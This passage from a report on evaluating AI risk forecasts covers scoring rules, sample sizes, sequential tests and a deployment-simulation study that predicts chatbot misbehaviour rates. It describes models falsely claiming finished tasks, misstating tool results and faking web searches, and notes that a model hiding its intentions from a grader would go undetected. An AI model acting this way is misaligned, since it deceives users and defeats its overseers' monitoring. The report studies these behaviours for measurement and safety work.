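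The same distortion appeared in real forecasts of US inflation and economic growth. When Lerch and colleagues graded four economic models only on the most extreme 10% or so of quarters, the model that had been best overall generally looked worse than a simple one. All four also seemed to predict inflation better a year ahead than for the current quarter, which makes no sense. The distortion is strongest when events are hard to predict, as AI disasters probably are.

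Suppose that five of 1,000 model releases lead to a disaster. An alarmist gave every release a 90% chance of disaster, and a careful forecaster gave every release 0.5%. On the five disasters, the alarmist's average Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.01 and the careful forecaster's is 0.99. On all 1,000 releases, the scores are 0.81 and 0.005. Investigators who check after an incident which red team had warned about the model are making only the first comparison, so they should also check how many other models that team had warned about.

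### Giving extreme outcomes more weight

Multiplying the penalty whenever a disaster happens rewards forecasters for overstating the risk, although it is reasonable to care more about disasters than about quiet years. If the organisers count every event 100 times under the Brier score, a forecaster who believes the risk is 1% gets the best expected score by saying about 50%. Lerch and colleagues explain that any weight that varies with the outcome distorts a proper score in this way.

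Weighted scoring rules avoid the problem by attaching the weights to the question instead. Forecasters might give the probability that attacks using Model M will cost more than $1 million, $10 million, $100 million and $1 billion in a year. Whatever happens, the organisers grade all four probabilities with the Brier score, then add up the scores with more weight on the larger amounts. Each score is proper and the weights are fixed in advance, so the total is proper too. The threshold-weighted continuous ranked probability score extends this method from four amounts to every possible amount.

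For example, the organisers might count only the top two amounts and weight them equally. A careful forecaster gives them probabilities of 4% and 1%, and an alarmist gives them 90% and 80%. In a year with a $300 million attack, the alarmist does better, scoring 0.65 against the careful forecaster's 0.92. In a year with no attack, the alarmist scores 1.45 and the careful forecaster 0.002. The alarmist would need more than five years with such an attack for every year without one to come out ahead. When Lerch and colleagues applied weighted scores to their simulation, the well-informed forecaster was first again and the extremist was last by a wide margin.

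Weighting is less useful when no extreme outcome has occurred. Lerch and colleagues warn that the better weighted score then goes to whoever gave the extreme region less probability, whether or not that was justified. They also found that weighted scores were generally not much better than ordinary ones at detecting which of two forecasts is superior. Weighting doesn't apply to a single yes-or-no question, such as whether an attack will pass $100 million, because there is only one threshold.

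The choice of score has already confused the debate over whether AI weather models can predict extremes. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, compared three AI models with a leading physics-based model on record heat, cold and wind in 2022. When they graded only the records that occurred, the physics-based model was generally best. When they used a threshold-weighted squared error, which also counts false alarms, it did considerably worse than all three AI models at longer forecast ranges. The physics-based model missed 47% of heat records, and 65% of the heat records it forecast never happened. Aurora, one of the AI models, missed 73% of heat records, but 29% of those it forecast never happened.

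Neither ranking is simply correct. The weighted error can penalise a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss of the same size, which is the wrong balance for somebody who fears misses more. Biegert and colleagues also separated calibration from discrimination and found that the models differed mostly in calibration, while all contained roughly the same information about extremes. Similarly, one AI risk assessment method could produce far more alarms than another even though both rank the dangers equally well. The developer could then keep either and recalibrate it.

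### Baselines

*On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) notes that Brier scores are low whenever the event is very rare. For example, if an event happens in 0.5% of cases, somebody who always forecasts 0.5% will score 0.004975, and somebody who always forecasts zero will score 0.005. A low score is therefore not evidence of skill unless one knows what a trivial method would have scored on the same questions.

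The usual way to make this comparison is the Brier skill score, which is 1 minus the method's score divided by the baseline's score. *Forecasting rare exceedance events* (Baggio and Muzy, 2026) uses the historical rate as the baseline. A perfect method scores 1, a method as good as the historical rate scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. In the example above, a method with a Brier score of 0.0045 has a skill score of about 0.10.

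The historical rate used as a skill score's baseline should come from earlier data, since calculating it from the outcomes under test builds hindsight into the baseline. MacKay warns that dividing by a baseline's score on the actual events can make a proper score improper. Subtracting the baseline's score is safer, because the forecaster can't affect the amount subtracted. MacKay also argues that there is no fair way to compare scores from sets of events with different frequencies, even after rescaling. If the specialists answered questions about cyberattacks and the crowd answered questions about epidemics, a skill score won't show which group is better.

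A harm that has never happened has a historical rate of zero, but a forecast of zero receives an infinite penalty under the logarithmic score if the harm then occurs. One old remedy is to add one imaginary event and one imaginary non-event to the record. After 100 releases without a disaster, this gives 1/102, or about 1%. That is probably too high for the worst harms, but the method makes a suitable baseline because it is fixed in advance and takes no expertise. For questions about trends, the natural baseline is "no change", such as forecasting as many reported incidents next year as this year. Simple baselines like these did well in a forecasting tournament described in the section on judging experts and forecasters.

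Red-teaming and capability evaluations need baselines too. Models with more users tend to have more incidents, whatever their abilities. If a cybersecurity test score predicts incidents no better than the number of users does, the test adds nothing to the prediction. Another useful baseline is the previous model's incident rate, which a developer can look up without running any tests.

### Grading yes-or-no findings

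Many methods give no probability at all. A red team may simply report that a model is or isn't dangerous, and a company's policy may turn a test score into "above the threshold" or "below" it. One can still grade these findings by counting four kinds of case. Suppose a red team assessed 200 releases and warned about 40 of them, the developers released them all without fixes, and five led to a serious incident:

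| | Incident | No incident |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | 4 hits | 36 false alarms |
| No warning | 1 miss | 159 correct all-clears |

The share of correct findings is a poor measure here. The red team was right in 163 of 200 cases, or 81.5%, but a team that never warned would have been right in 97.5%. The hit rate and the false alarm rate are more informative when reported together. The hit rate is the share of incidents that followed a warning (4 of 5, or 80%), and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless releases that drew a warning (36 of 195, or 18%). The hit rate minus the false alarm rate is the Peirce skill score, about 0.62 in this case, which Baggio and Muzy use as their main measure for yes-or-no forecasts. A team that always warns or never warns scores zero.

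A team can get a good Peirce score while raising many false alarms. No disaster followed nine out of ten of this team's warnings, and whether that is acceptable depends on how harmful a delayed release would be compared with a missed disaster. A false alarm can also identify a real weakness. The team may have proved that the model would write attack code, but no criminal used it, so the warning was wrong only as a prediction of harm.

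A yes-or-no finding also doesn't record how likely the team thought an incident was. The team may have warned about two models, one it thought 2% likely to cause an incident and another it thought 60% likely. Both warnings are counted the same way, so nobody can tell afterwards whether the team knew which model was more likely to cause an incident.

Reducing the outcome to yes or no also loses information. If the threshold is $100 million, an attack that costs $95 million counts the same as no attack. Baggio and Muzy measured this loss by building two kinds of model to predict strong wind and heavy rain in southeastern France. One was trained only on whether past weather had crossed a threshold, and the other on the actual wind speeds and rainfall. The second kind's advantage grew as crossing the threshold became rarer. People who record AI incidents should therefore write down the size of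 the damage, even if the forecast is only about whether it passes a threshold.

The simplest way to avoid the first loss is to ask the red team for a probability along with its finding. If it won't give one, the developer can estimate it from the team's record. Of the 40 releases with a warning, 10% led to an incident, and of the 160 without one, about 0.6% did. The developer can treat a future warning as a forecast of 10% and a future all-clear as a forecast of 0.6%, then compare the scores of these forecasts on later releases with those of the panel and the crowd.

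## How many outcomes a comparison needs

A proper score favours the better forecaster in the long run, but luck can decide a short comparison. MacKay compares a perfect forecaster with one whose probabilities are always ten percentage points off. On questions with roughly even odds, the worse forecaster still scores better 16% of the time after 100 questions and 2% of the time after 400. *Regions of Reliability in the Evaluation of Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts* (Marcotte, Zantedeschi and colleagues, 2023) tested five common proper scores on forecasts of several quantities at once. It found that in realistic conditions the scores often failed to distinguish a badly flawed forecast from the true distribution. Rare events make the problem worse, because most outcomes are non-events that every forecaster expected.

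### When there have been no incidents

Suppose developers have released 60 models without a serious incident. If every release had the same probability p of an incident, independently of the others, the chance of this record would be (1 − p)^60. That is 55% if p is 1% and 16% if p is 3%, so the record does not rule out either value.

The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record of n releases would have only a 5% chance. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), the exact formula that *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* uses for small medical trials. Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. Since ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, p is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 60 releases, the rule gives 5% and the exact formula gives 4.9%, so 60 clean releases are compatible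 with a rate of one serious incident per 20 releases.

Drug companies apply the same rule to side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that the rule can make such a side effect look more common than it is, because a small trial gives a high bound however safe the drug is. Likewise, the 5% is a limit on what 60 releases can show, not an estimate of the risk.

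The developer needs 299 clean releases in a row to bring the bound down to 1%, and will probably not get them even if the true rate is well below 1%. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) puts the chance of such a run at 22% if the true rate is 0.5%.

Counting conversations instead of releases doesn't help. If each of the 60 models handled 100 million conversations, the rule of three gives an upper bound of three incidents per 6 billion conversations. Multiplying that rate by 100 million conversations per release gives 5% again.

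The bound also covers only one kind of harm. A developer may want to claim that 60 clean releases limit the risk of 20 kinds of harm at once, such as cyberattacks and epidemics. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) explains that such a claim needs a correction for the number of kinds. The simplest correction divides the 5% error rate by 20, which raises the bound for each harm from 4.9% to 9.5%.

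### Two methods that disagree by a factor of three

Suppose method A estimates a 1% chance of a serious incident for every release, and method B estimates 3%. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the actual record if A is right divided by its probability if B is right. Each release without a serious incident multiplies the ratio by 0.99/0.97, or about 1.02, and each release with one multiplies it by 0.01/0.03, or one third.

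| Record | Likelihood ratio (above 1 favours A) |
|---|---|
| 20 releases, no incident | 1.5 |
| 100 releases, no incident | 7.7 |
| 100 releases, one incident | 2.5 |
| 100 releases, two incidents | 0.82 |
| 100 releases, three incidents | 0.27 |

Twenty clean releases are barely evidence at all. A hundred are moderate evidence for A, but a single incident cancels about 54 clean releases, and a second one tips the balance slightly towards B. The record can also point the wrong way. If A is exactly right, there is a 26% chance of two or more incidents in 100 releases, which would favour B. If B is exactly right, there is a 19% chance of none or one, which would favour A. (The likelihood ratio can also set how much weight to give each method, which the section on deciding without a validated method takes up.)

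Planning a comparison requires knowing its statistical power, the chance that it detects a real difference. Researchers conventionally accept a 5% risk of a false finding and aim for 80% power. For 300 releases, A predicts three incidents and B predicts nine. If the developer decides in advance to reject A after seven or more incidents, the chance of rejecting it is 3.3% if A is right and 80% if B is right. With only 100 releases, the developer would have to set the threshold at four incidents to keep the false-finding rate below 5%, and the power would be 35%. If developers release thirty comparable models a year, 300 releases take ten years.

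The number of incidents matters more than the number of releases. If A's estimate were 0.1% and B's 0.3%, the developer would still need to expect about three incidents under A's estimate and nine under B's, which would take 3,000 releases. The size of the disagreement also matters. Telling 1% from 1.5% takes about 3,000 releases, while telling the crowd's 0.3% from the panel's 4% takes only about 75 model-years. Two large attacks in that time would be evidence against the crowd's estimate.

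### The earthquake study

These calculations assume that one of the two methods is exactly right, which is unlikely. The true rate might be 2% or 5%. Serafini and colleagues studied how to compare earthquake forecasts without that assumption, and their results are much less encouraging.

Their work concerns the Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability, which tests forecasts from around the world against later earthquakes. Forecasters divide a region into small bins and estimate how likely an earthquake is in each. The simplest case that Serafini and colleagues analyse has 10,000 bins, all with the same true probability. One forecaster estimates 0.001 for every bin and so expects ten bins to have an earthquake, while the other estimates a third of that and expects 3.3.

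The comparison starts by counting the bins that had an earthquake and using that count to calculate a 95% confidence interval for the true probability. The interval is calculated with an exact method because the usual bell-curve approximation fails for rare events. The next step is to calculate the expected difference between the two forecasters' scores at each end of the interval. If the difference favours the same forecaster at both ends, the data support a preference; otherwise, the result is "no preference".

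Under the Brier score, the data favour the higher forecast only if more than 12 bins have an earthquake, and the lower forecast only if fewer than two do. So a forecaster who expects ten earthquakes, and is exactly right to, needs at least 13 to win. Serafini and colleagues give the chance of each result:

| Result under the Brier score | If the higher forecast is correct | If the lower forecast is correct |
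|---|---|---|
| Preference for the higher forecast | 21% | about 0% |
| No preference | 79% | 85% |
| Preference for the lower forecast | 0.05% | 15% |

The logarithmic score does slightly better when the higher forecast is correct, selecting that forecast 30% of the time. The procedure almost never selects the wrong forecaster, but it usually selects neither, even with 10,000 observations and forecasts that differ by a factor of three.

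Methods A and B had an 80% chance of a clear result with almost the same expected numbers of events, three and nine. The results differ because the earlier test checked whether seven incidents were too many for A to be exactly right, while the earthquake procedure compares how close the two forecasts are to the true rate, whatever it is. Under the Brier score, A and B tie if the true rate is 2%, which is six incidents in 300 releases. Seven incidents are strong evidence against a rate of 1% but not against a rate just under 2%, at which A would still be the better forecast. By this standard, the developer would need at least 12 incidents to prefer B and at most one to prefer A. The chance of a correct preference after 300 releases is about 20%, whichever method is right. Raising it to 80% takes roughly 1,400 releases if A is right and 1,900 if B is.

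The stricter standard is better for choosing between risk assessment methods, because nobody expects either method's probabilities to be exact. The 300 releases are best treated as a minimum.

Serafini and colleagues treat "no preference" as a legitimate result. It may mean that the forecasts are about equally good, that there are too few data, or that the bins are the wrong size. They recommend calculating the chance of getting a preference before looking at the observations. If a developer finds that this chance is 20%, it knows in advance that a result of "no preference" will be almost no evidence about whether its methods are equally good.

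A more realistic simulation used a five-year forecast for Italy, with a different probability in each of 8,993 cells. The exact method doesn't apply there, so the simulation tested the usual bell-curve approximation. For the logarithmic score, the approximation's 95% intervals contained the true difference 88% to 96% of the time. It was unreliable for the Brier score, because a few rare events make the score jump and the differences don't follow a bell curve. Standard statistical software often uses this approximation by default, so people comparing AI forecasts should check it by simulation first.

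### A score that preferred the wrong forecast

The main purpose of the earthquake study was to examine the parimutuel gambling score, which the Collaboratory had used to rank forecasts. The score treats each forecast as a bet and rewards forecasters for doing better than the group's average. If a forecaster gives an earthquake a probability of p and the group's average is m, the reward is p/m − 1 if the earthquake happens and (1 − p)/(1 − m) − 1 if it doesn't.

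If the true probability is q, the expected reward is (p − m)(q − m) / (m(1 − m)). This is positive whenever the forecast and the truth are on the same side of the average, so a forecaster gains by moving away from the average in the direction of the truth, and can gain more by going past it. Suppose the truth is 0.1%, one forecaster says exactly that, and another says 0.05%. A third forecaster who says 0.12% then has a higher expected reward than the one who is right, so the gambling score is improper.

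With exactly two forecasters, this problem does not occur, and the score gives the same ranking on average as the Brier score. But the problem returns if an evaluator compares each forecaster separately with a reference forecast and then ranks them by their winnings. Serafini and colleagues repeated the case of 10,000 bins with a reference forecast five times too high. When the true probability was 0.001, the score preferred the forecast of one third of that value 33% of the time and almost never preferred the correct forecast.

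More data would not have solved this, because the score was wrong on average. Rewarding AI forecasters for beating their colleagues' average creates the same problem. If most of the panel overstates a risk, a forecaster scores best on average by understating it and, in a large enough panel, by answering zero.

### What makes the wait longer

All of these figures depend on four assumptions, none of which is true of AI: incidents are independent, the methods and models stay the same, there are only two methods, and every incident counts equally.

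#### Shared causes

Many products run on the same underlying model, and a jailbreak that works on one may work on all of them. If a single flaw in a shared component caused all three incidents in the last row of the likelihood-ratio table, they are closer to one incident than to three, and the evidence changes from nearly 4 to 1 in favor of B to about 2.5 to 1 in favor of A.

Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024), in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, analyse the same problem in elections. Each presidential election gives results for 50 states and the District of Columbia, which might seem to offer 51 tests of a forecaster. But a polling error in one state usually appears in others. If every pair of states has a correlation of ρ in whether the forecast is right, then the variance of the forecaster's measured accuracy after T elections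 with N states each is

σ²(1 − ρ)/(NT) + σ²ρ/T

where σ² is the variance for a single state. Adding states shrinks the first term but not the second, which only more elections can reduce.

The same formula applies to model families. With ten families of ten releases each and a correlation of 0.5 within a family, 100 releases give about as much information as 18 independent ones. Adding more releases from the same ten families could not raise that figure above 20.

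Grimmer and colleagues simulated future elections, generously assuming that one published forecast from 2020 was exactly right and that nothing about elections ever changed. That forecast needed 84 years of state results to reliably beat *The Economist*'s on the Brier score. Even 4,000 years were not enough when the two were compared on average error in predicted electoral votes. Results from a few real elections can also be misleading. Forecasts based on polls had smaller errors than forecasts based on the economy and similar factors in 2008 and 2012, but larger errors in 2016 and 2020. Over all four elections, the two approaches were about equally accurate.

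These connections are often hard to see in incident records. *RiskNet* (2026), a dataset built from news coverage, sorted about 265,000 reports of specific AI events into 54,386 incidents, an average of 4.87 reports each, with far more for a few famous cases. Counting reports as outcomes would therefore overstate the evidence about fivefold. Even after duplicate reports are removed, separate incidents may have the same cause. The AI Incident Database classes some of these as "variants", which *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) describes as events whose causes, harms and type of system resemble those of an earlier incident. A careful comparison would group variants together and report the number of groups as well as the number of incidents.

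#### Changing models

Pooling releases from different generations of models can favour the wrong method. Suppose the true rate was 1% for 200 older releases, matching A's estimate, and rose to 3% for the latest 100, matching B's. The full record would contain about five incidents in 300 releases, which favours A by a ratio of 1.7, although B is right about the models now coming out. Using only recent releases avoids this but discards two-thirds of the data. Similarly, Grimmer and colleagues say that if different election forecasters are best in different periods, telling them apart takes even longer than the paper's simulations suggest.

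#### Many methods

A developer might compare its current method, A, with twenty alternatives. If each comparison has a 5% chance of a false finding and the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false finding is 64%. To hold that chance to 5%, the developer would have to limit the chance of a false finding in each comparison to 0.25%. With 300 releases, it would then need ten incidents instead of seven to reject A in favour of B, and the power would fall from 80% to 41%.

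Picking the method with the best record is no safer. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated forecasting tournaments of about 100 questions with many contestants of varying skill. The more accurate of two forecasters usually scored better, but the overall winner was less likely than one would expect to be among the best few, because there were many mediocre contestants and one of them often got lucky.

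#### Heavy-tailed severity

Severity is heavy-tailed when a few events cause most of the damage. If 99 attacks cost $1 million each and one costs $1 billion, the largest accounts for 91% of the total. Comparing methods by how well they predicted total damage would then depend almost entirely on a single outcome.

Self-driving car incidents are among the best documented of any AI system, but few are serious. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* examined 75 incidents between July 2014 and February 2025 and rated 96% of them negligible or minor. Only three were rated "substantial", so more than ten years of records gave three outcomes for testing a forecast of serious harm.

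Forecasts of the worst cases are even harder to check. Suppose two methods both forecast that 1% of releases will lead to an attack costing over $100 million, but one forecasts that 10% of those attacks will cost over $1 billion and the other forecasts 50%. Even if one of them is exactly right, telling them apart takes about eight attacks costing over $100 million, or about 800 releases. *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* (Brehmer and Strokorb, 2019) proved a more general limit. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) explains that, because of this result, no proper score can reliably distinguish forecasts by how they treat the most extreme outcomes. A forecast can be wrong about those outcomes and still have an expected score almost as good as the true distribution's, because they contribute so little to the average.

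### Checking as each outcome arrives

Evaluators are unlikely to wait ten years before looking at the results. But ordinary statistical tests assume that the number of outcomes is fixed in advance, and checking repeatedly raises the chance of a false finding. Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, simulated a comparison of two equally good forecasters over 600 outcomes. An evaluator who also checked after 150, 300 and 450 outcomes, and stopped at the first significant result, wrongly declared a winner 12% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

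Henzi and Ziegel's solution is the e-value, a measure of evidence that remains valid however often one checks it. It works like the money held by a gambler who starts with $1 and bets against method A at the odds implied by A's forecasts. If those forecasts are right, the bets are fair, so the gambler gains nothing on average and has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. The developer can therefore check the gambler's money after every release and reject A as soon as it reaches $20, with at most a 5% risk of rejecting A wrongly.

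The likelihood ratio of B over A works the same way. An incident multiplies the gambler's money by 3 (0.03/0.01), and a clean release multiplies it by about 0.98 (0.97/0.99). If A is right, the average multiplier is 0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × (0.97/0.99), which equals 1. Three incidents in the first 17 releases would take the gambler past $20, and the developer could stop there. If B is right but the incidents are more spread out, reaching $20 takes a few hundred releases on average.

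Like the 300-release calculation, this version tests whether A is exactly right. Henzi and Ziegel also give a version that tests whether A is at least as good as B under a chosen score. For the Brier score, it replaces A's 1% with 2%, the incident probability at which the two methods have equal expected scores. An incident then multiplies the gambler's money by only 1.5 (0.03/0.02), so the test needs at least eight incidents to conclude that A is worse, even if they occur in consecutive releases. If B is right, the test needs about 1,400 releases on average.

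E-values can be checked at any time, but they usually have less power than an ordinary test with a fixed number of outcomes. The two mostly agreed, though, when Henzi and Ziegel applied them to rain forecasts at four European airports. Delays in learning the outcomes reduce power further. Multiplying the e-values together works only if each outcome is known before the next forecast, and one-year forecasts for models released every month overlap. The evaluator must then split the forecasts into separate sequences that don't overlap and average the sequences' e-values. Late reports add to the delay, and the average lag for the self-driving incidents was 170 days.

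Henzi and Ziegel's test also starts from the strong assumption that A is at least as good as B on every release, so rejecting it shows only that B was better at some point. Choe and Ramdas (2021), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, test which forecaster has been better on average so far, which is usually what a developer wants to know. Their method calculates a confidence interval for the average score difference and updates it after every outcome, with a 95% chance that all the intervals contain the true value. It doesn't assume that conditions stay the same, so it suits models that keep changing. The main version requires a score with a limited range, such as the Brier score, so the logarithmic score needs a different version.

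Choe and Ramdas applied this to 25,165 baseball games played between 2010 and 2019, comparing forecasts from the website FiveThirtyEight with Las Vegas betting odds. The odds were better on average, but the interval didn't show this until about 10,000 games had been included. AI risk forecasts may be much further apart than these were, which would reduce the number of outcomes needed. But serious AI incidents are very rare, while baseball has more than 2,000 games a year and each side wins about half the time.

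Sequential tests let a developer stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough, but they don't make evidence accumulate faster. If no incidents occur, the likelihood ratio takes 147 releases to reach 20 in favour of A's forecast of 1% over B's forecast of 3%, or about five years at thirty releases a year. If the forecasts are 0.1% and 0.3%, it takes about 1,500 releases, or fifty years.

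## Testing methods on commoner misbehaviour in deployed models

A developer can't wait fifty years to find out which method works. It can instead test how well each method predicts misbehaviour that happens every day, such as a chatbot inventing the result of a web search, and then consider whether the method that does best is also likely to be best at predicting severe harm.

Common faults provide far more data for comparing methods than serious incidents do. Telling methods A and B apart took at least 300 releases, because A predicted three incidents in 300 releases and B predicted nine. Suppose the two also disagree about a common fault, which A predicts in 10 of every 100,000 conversations and B in 30. For a sample of 30,000 conversations, they again predict three and nine cases, and Model M, with 500 million conversations a month, handles 30,000 in about three minutes.

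Whether the ranking carries over to severe harm is a separate question, and more conversations don't answer it. (The next section sets out what makes one event a fair stand-in for another.)

### OpenAI's deployment simulation study

Deployment simulation re-runs real past conversations with an unreleased model to predict how often it will misbehave in use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested the method at OpenAI on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. The conversations came from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

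The researchers pick random user messages from conversations with the current model, delete everything after each one, and have the new model write the next reply. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before, and the team adds any it finds to its list of known kinds. A grader, another AI model with fixed instructions, then checks the replies for everything on the list. The share it flags is the forecast. After the release, the same grader checks real conversations with the new model, and the researchers compare the two rates. For hateful content from GPT-5.4, for example, the forecast was 25 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 39.

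Eleven of the list's 20 categories covered harmful content and sensitive conversations, such as harassment, help with violent crime and encouragement of delusions. The other nine mostly covered misleading conduct, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task or misstating what a tool had returned. GPT-5.4's real rates of these behaviours ranged from 2 to 322 per 100,000 replies.

The team made its forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 after the fact, but GPT-5.4 gave a stricter test. The team registered its first forecasts for that model on 6 March 2026, before the release, then improved the simulation and registered its main forecasts on 20 April. The outcomes came from conversations between 12 and 26 March, but nobody on the team looked at them until 21 April, so the main forecasts were blind to the outcomes even though they came after the release.

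### The rival forecasts

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two other ways of forecasting. The simpler one assumes that GPT-5.4 misbehaves at the same rate as GPT-5.2. The other uses an existing OpenAI test called Challenging Prompts, a set of real user prompts that OpenAI selected because earlier models had misbehaved on them.

Scores on such a test are far higher than real rates. GPT-5.4 gave a hateful reply to 5.7% of the challenging prompts in that category but to only 0.039% of real messages. To turn scores into rates, the researchers took the three previous models and fitted a line for each category:

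log q = α log x + β

Here x is the share of challenging prompts that drew an unsafe reply, q is the real rate of misbehaviour in use, and α and β are the fitted numbers. If α is 1, a model that fails twice as many of the prompts should misbehave twice as often in use. If α is 0.5, it should misbehave about 1.4 times as often. The researchers then put GPT-5.4's x into the formula to forecast its q.

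This maps test results to real-world rates, like the specialists' curve for cyberattacks, but it uses data instead of judgment. However, each line has two parameters fitted to only three data points. The conversion is also unreliable when a model passes every prompt. No GPT-5-series model failed any of the extremism prompts, so the formula forecast 0.1 cases per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 4.6. Some of the rival method's errors may therefore come from the conversion rather than the prompts.

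### What the forecasts got right and wrong

Challenging Prompts covers only nine of the categories, so the comparisons with it are smaller.

| | Deployment simulation | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of 13 large changes | 12 right | 7 right (Challenging Prompts) |
| Direction of 14 smaller changes | 8 right | 9 right (Challenging Prompts) |
| GPT-5.4's rates, nine categories | better on 6 | better on 3 (Challenging Prompts) |
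| GPT-5.4's rates, all 20 categories | better on 11 | better on 9 (no change) |

A change counts as large if the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 between one release and the next. One method got 12 of the 13 large changes right, and its rival got seven. Three of the rival's six errors were ties on extremism, where it found no unsafe replies from either model. Leaving those three out narrows the gap to nine against seven out of ten. On the smaller changes, neither method did much better than chance.

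Across 60 forecasts for three releases, the predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is weaker evidence of skill than it seems, because some of these behaviours are a hundred times as common as others, and any method that reflects this will have a high correlation. In Williams and colleagues' figures for GPT-5.4, the simulation's predictions have a correlation of about 0.88 with the real rates, compared with about 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates.

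The registered tests used the logarithmic score. The simulation had a better average score than Challenging Prompts over the nine categories. If the two methods were equally good, each of the nine differences could as easily have favoured the other method. There are 512 possible combinations of directions for the nine differences, and 24 of them give an average at least as favourable to the simulation as the one observed, so the p-value is 24/512, or 0.047.

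This result is weaker than it looks. The forecasts made before the release gave a p-value of 0.13, and the improved ones from April gave 0.006. The researchers then found a mistake in how they had converted the rival method's scores. Correcting it improved the rival method's performance and raised the p-value from 0.006 to 0.047. Because they made the correction after seeing the outcomes, they do not treat the result as confirmatory.

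The simulation did no better overall than assuming that rates would stay the same as GPT-5.2's (p = 0.66), and its average score was slightly worse. A few common behaviours dominate that average. GPT-5.4 presented made-up facts as true 322 times per 100,000 replies, whereas the simulation had forecast 127 and GPT-5.2's rate was 268. The simulation would have had the better average if this category were excluded, and would have been much further behind if its best category, lying about tools, were excluded instead. The registered data also gave GPT-5.2's rate for made-up facts as 74 instead of 268, and with that typing error the simulation had the better average.

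Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation beat the no-change forecast on eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. This is another example of the forecaster's dilemma, because the researchers selected the categories by their outcomes. A no-change forecast must be wrong by at least a factor of 1.5 on all 11, and nobody knows before a release which categories will change that much.

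The largest error was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had run a search. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. A forecast that assumed no change would have been closer, at 11 per 100,000.

To find the cause, the researchers also re-ran GPT-5.4 on its own real conversations. The users' messages were the same, so any remaining gap between the simulated and real rates must have come from the simulated environment. Most of the largest errors, including this one, came mainly from the environment. If the simulated environment had matched the real one perfectly, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. The team says it has since fixed what it suspects was the main fault, a difference between the software that generated the simulated replies and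 the software that serves users.

Tool use is harder to simulate. A coding agent may make hundreds of calls to other programs in one task, and running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. The researchers therefore used another model to simulate the tools' responses. They tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. At first, a model shown a real and a simulated run side by side mistook the simulated one for real only 11.6% of the time. That rose to 49.5%, close to chance, once the simulator had access to the original run, the code and records of past tool calls.

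OpenAI has since used the method on a newer model, GPT-6 Astra. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, Astra drew about half as many high-severity flags as GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*. This result is a forecast, so it tests the method only when someone compares it with the rates in actual use.

### The grader and the number of tests

The forecasts and the measured outcomes both relied on the same grader. If it misses half of all cases, a true rate of 40 per 100,000 appears as 20 in both the simulation and real use, and the forecast looks perfect. False alarms also go unnoticed because they raise both rates together. Wrongly flagging five replies in every 100,000 adds five to each rate, which is more than GPT-5.4's entire measured rate for self-harm (3.7). The agreement therefore shows that the simulation can predict what this grader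 will flag. To find out whether the flags are right, people would have to check samples of both flagged and unflagged replies.

For misleading conduct, the grader also reads the model's written reasoning, which may reveal that the model knew a statement was false. This works only while models reason openly. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. If a future model hides its intentions from the grader, the forecast and the measured outcome will both be too low, and comparing them won't reveal the error.

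OpenAI was also testing its own method on private data, so outsiders can't repeat the analysis. In the study's favour, the team registered its hypotheses in advance and reported two corrections that made the method's results look worse.

The study tested the method less thoroughly than the number of conversations suggests. If a behaviour occurs in 35 of every 100,000 conversations, a sample of 700,000 contains about 250 cases, enough to measure the rate to within roughly 12%. But the study made blind forecasts for only one release, and its 20 categories share a simulator, a model and a grader, so one fault can affect them all. Another real test requires another release, and OpenAI makes several a year.

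### A version that outsiders can run

Researchers outside a company cannot see its users' conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. WildChat's users had agreed to publication in return for free access to ChatGPT. Sheahan and Carroll had five OpenAI models write new final replies to about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the rates of misbehaviour in those replies with the rates in OpenAI's private data.

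The correlation on this test was 0.65, and 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. In the main study, which used three of the models, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private data. Forecasts from WildChat also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in 63.9% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. These forecasts are useful to an outsider with no other data, but it would be hard to base a close decision on them.

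According to Sheahan and Carroll, the forecast errors for six kinds of misbehaviour connected with tools and long tasks were about 37 times those for the other categories. About two-thirds of the conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting, so they contain little of the work that people now give to AI agents. Grading without access to the models' reasoning, as an outsider would have to, raised the average error for misleading conduct only from 3.6-fold to 4-fold.

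### When a model recognises a test

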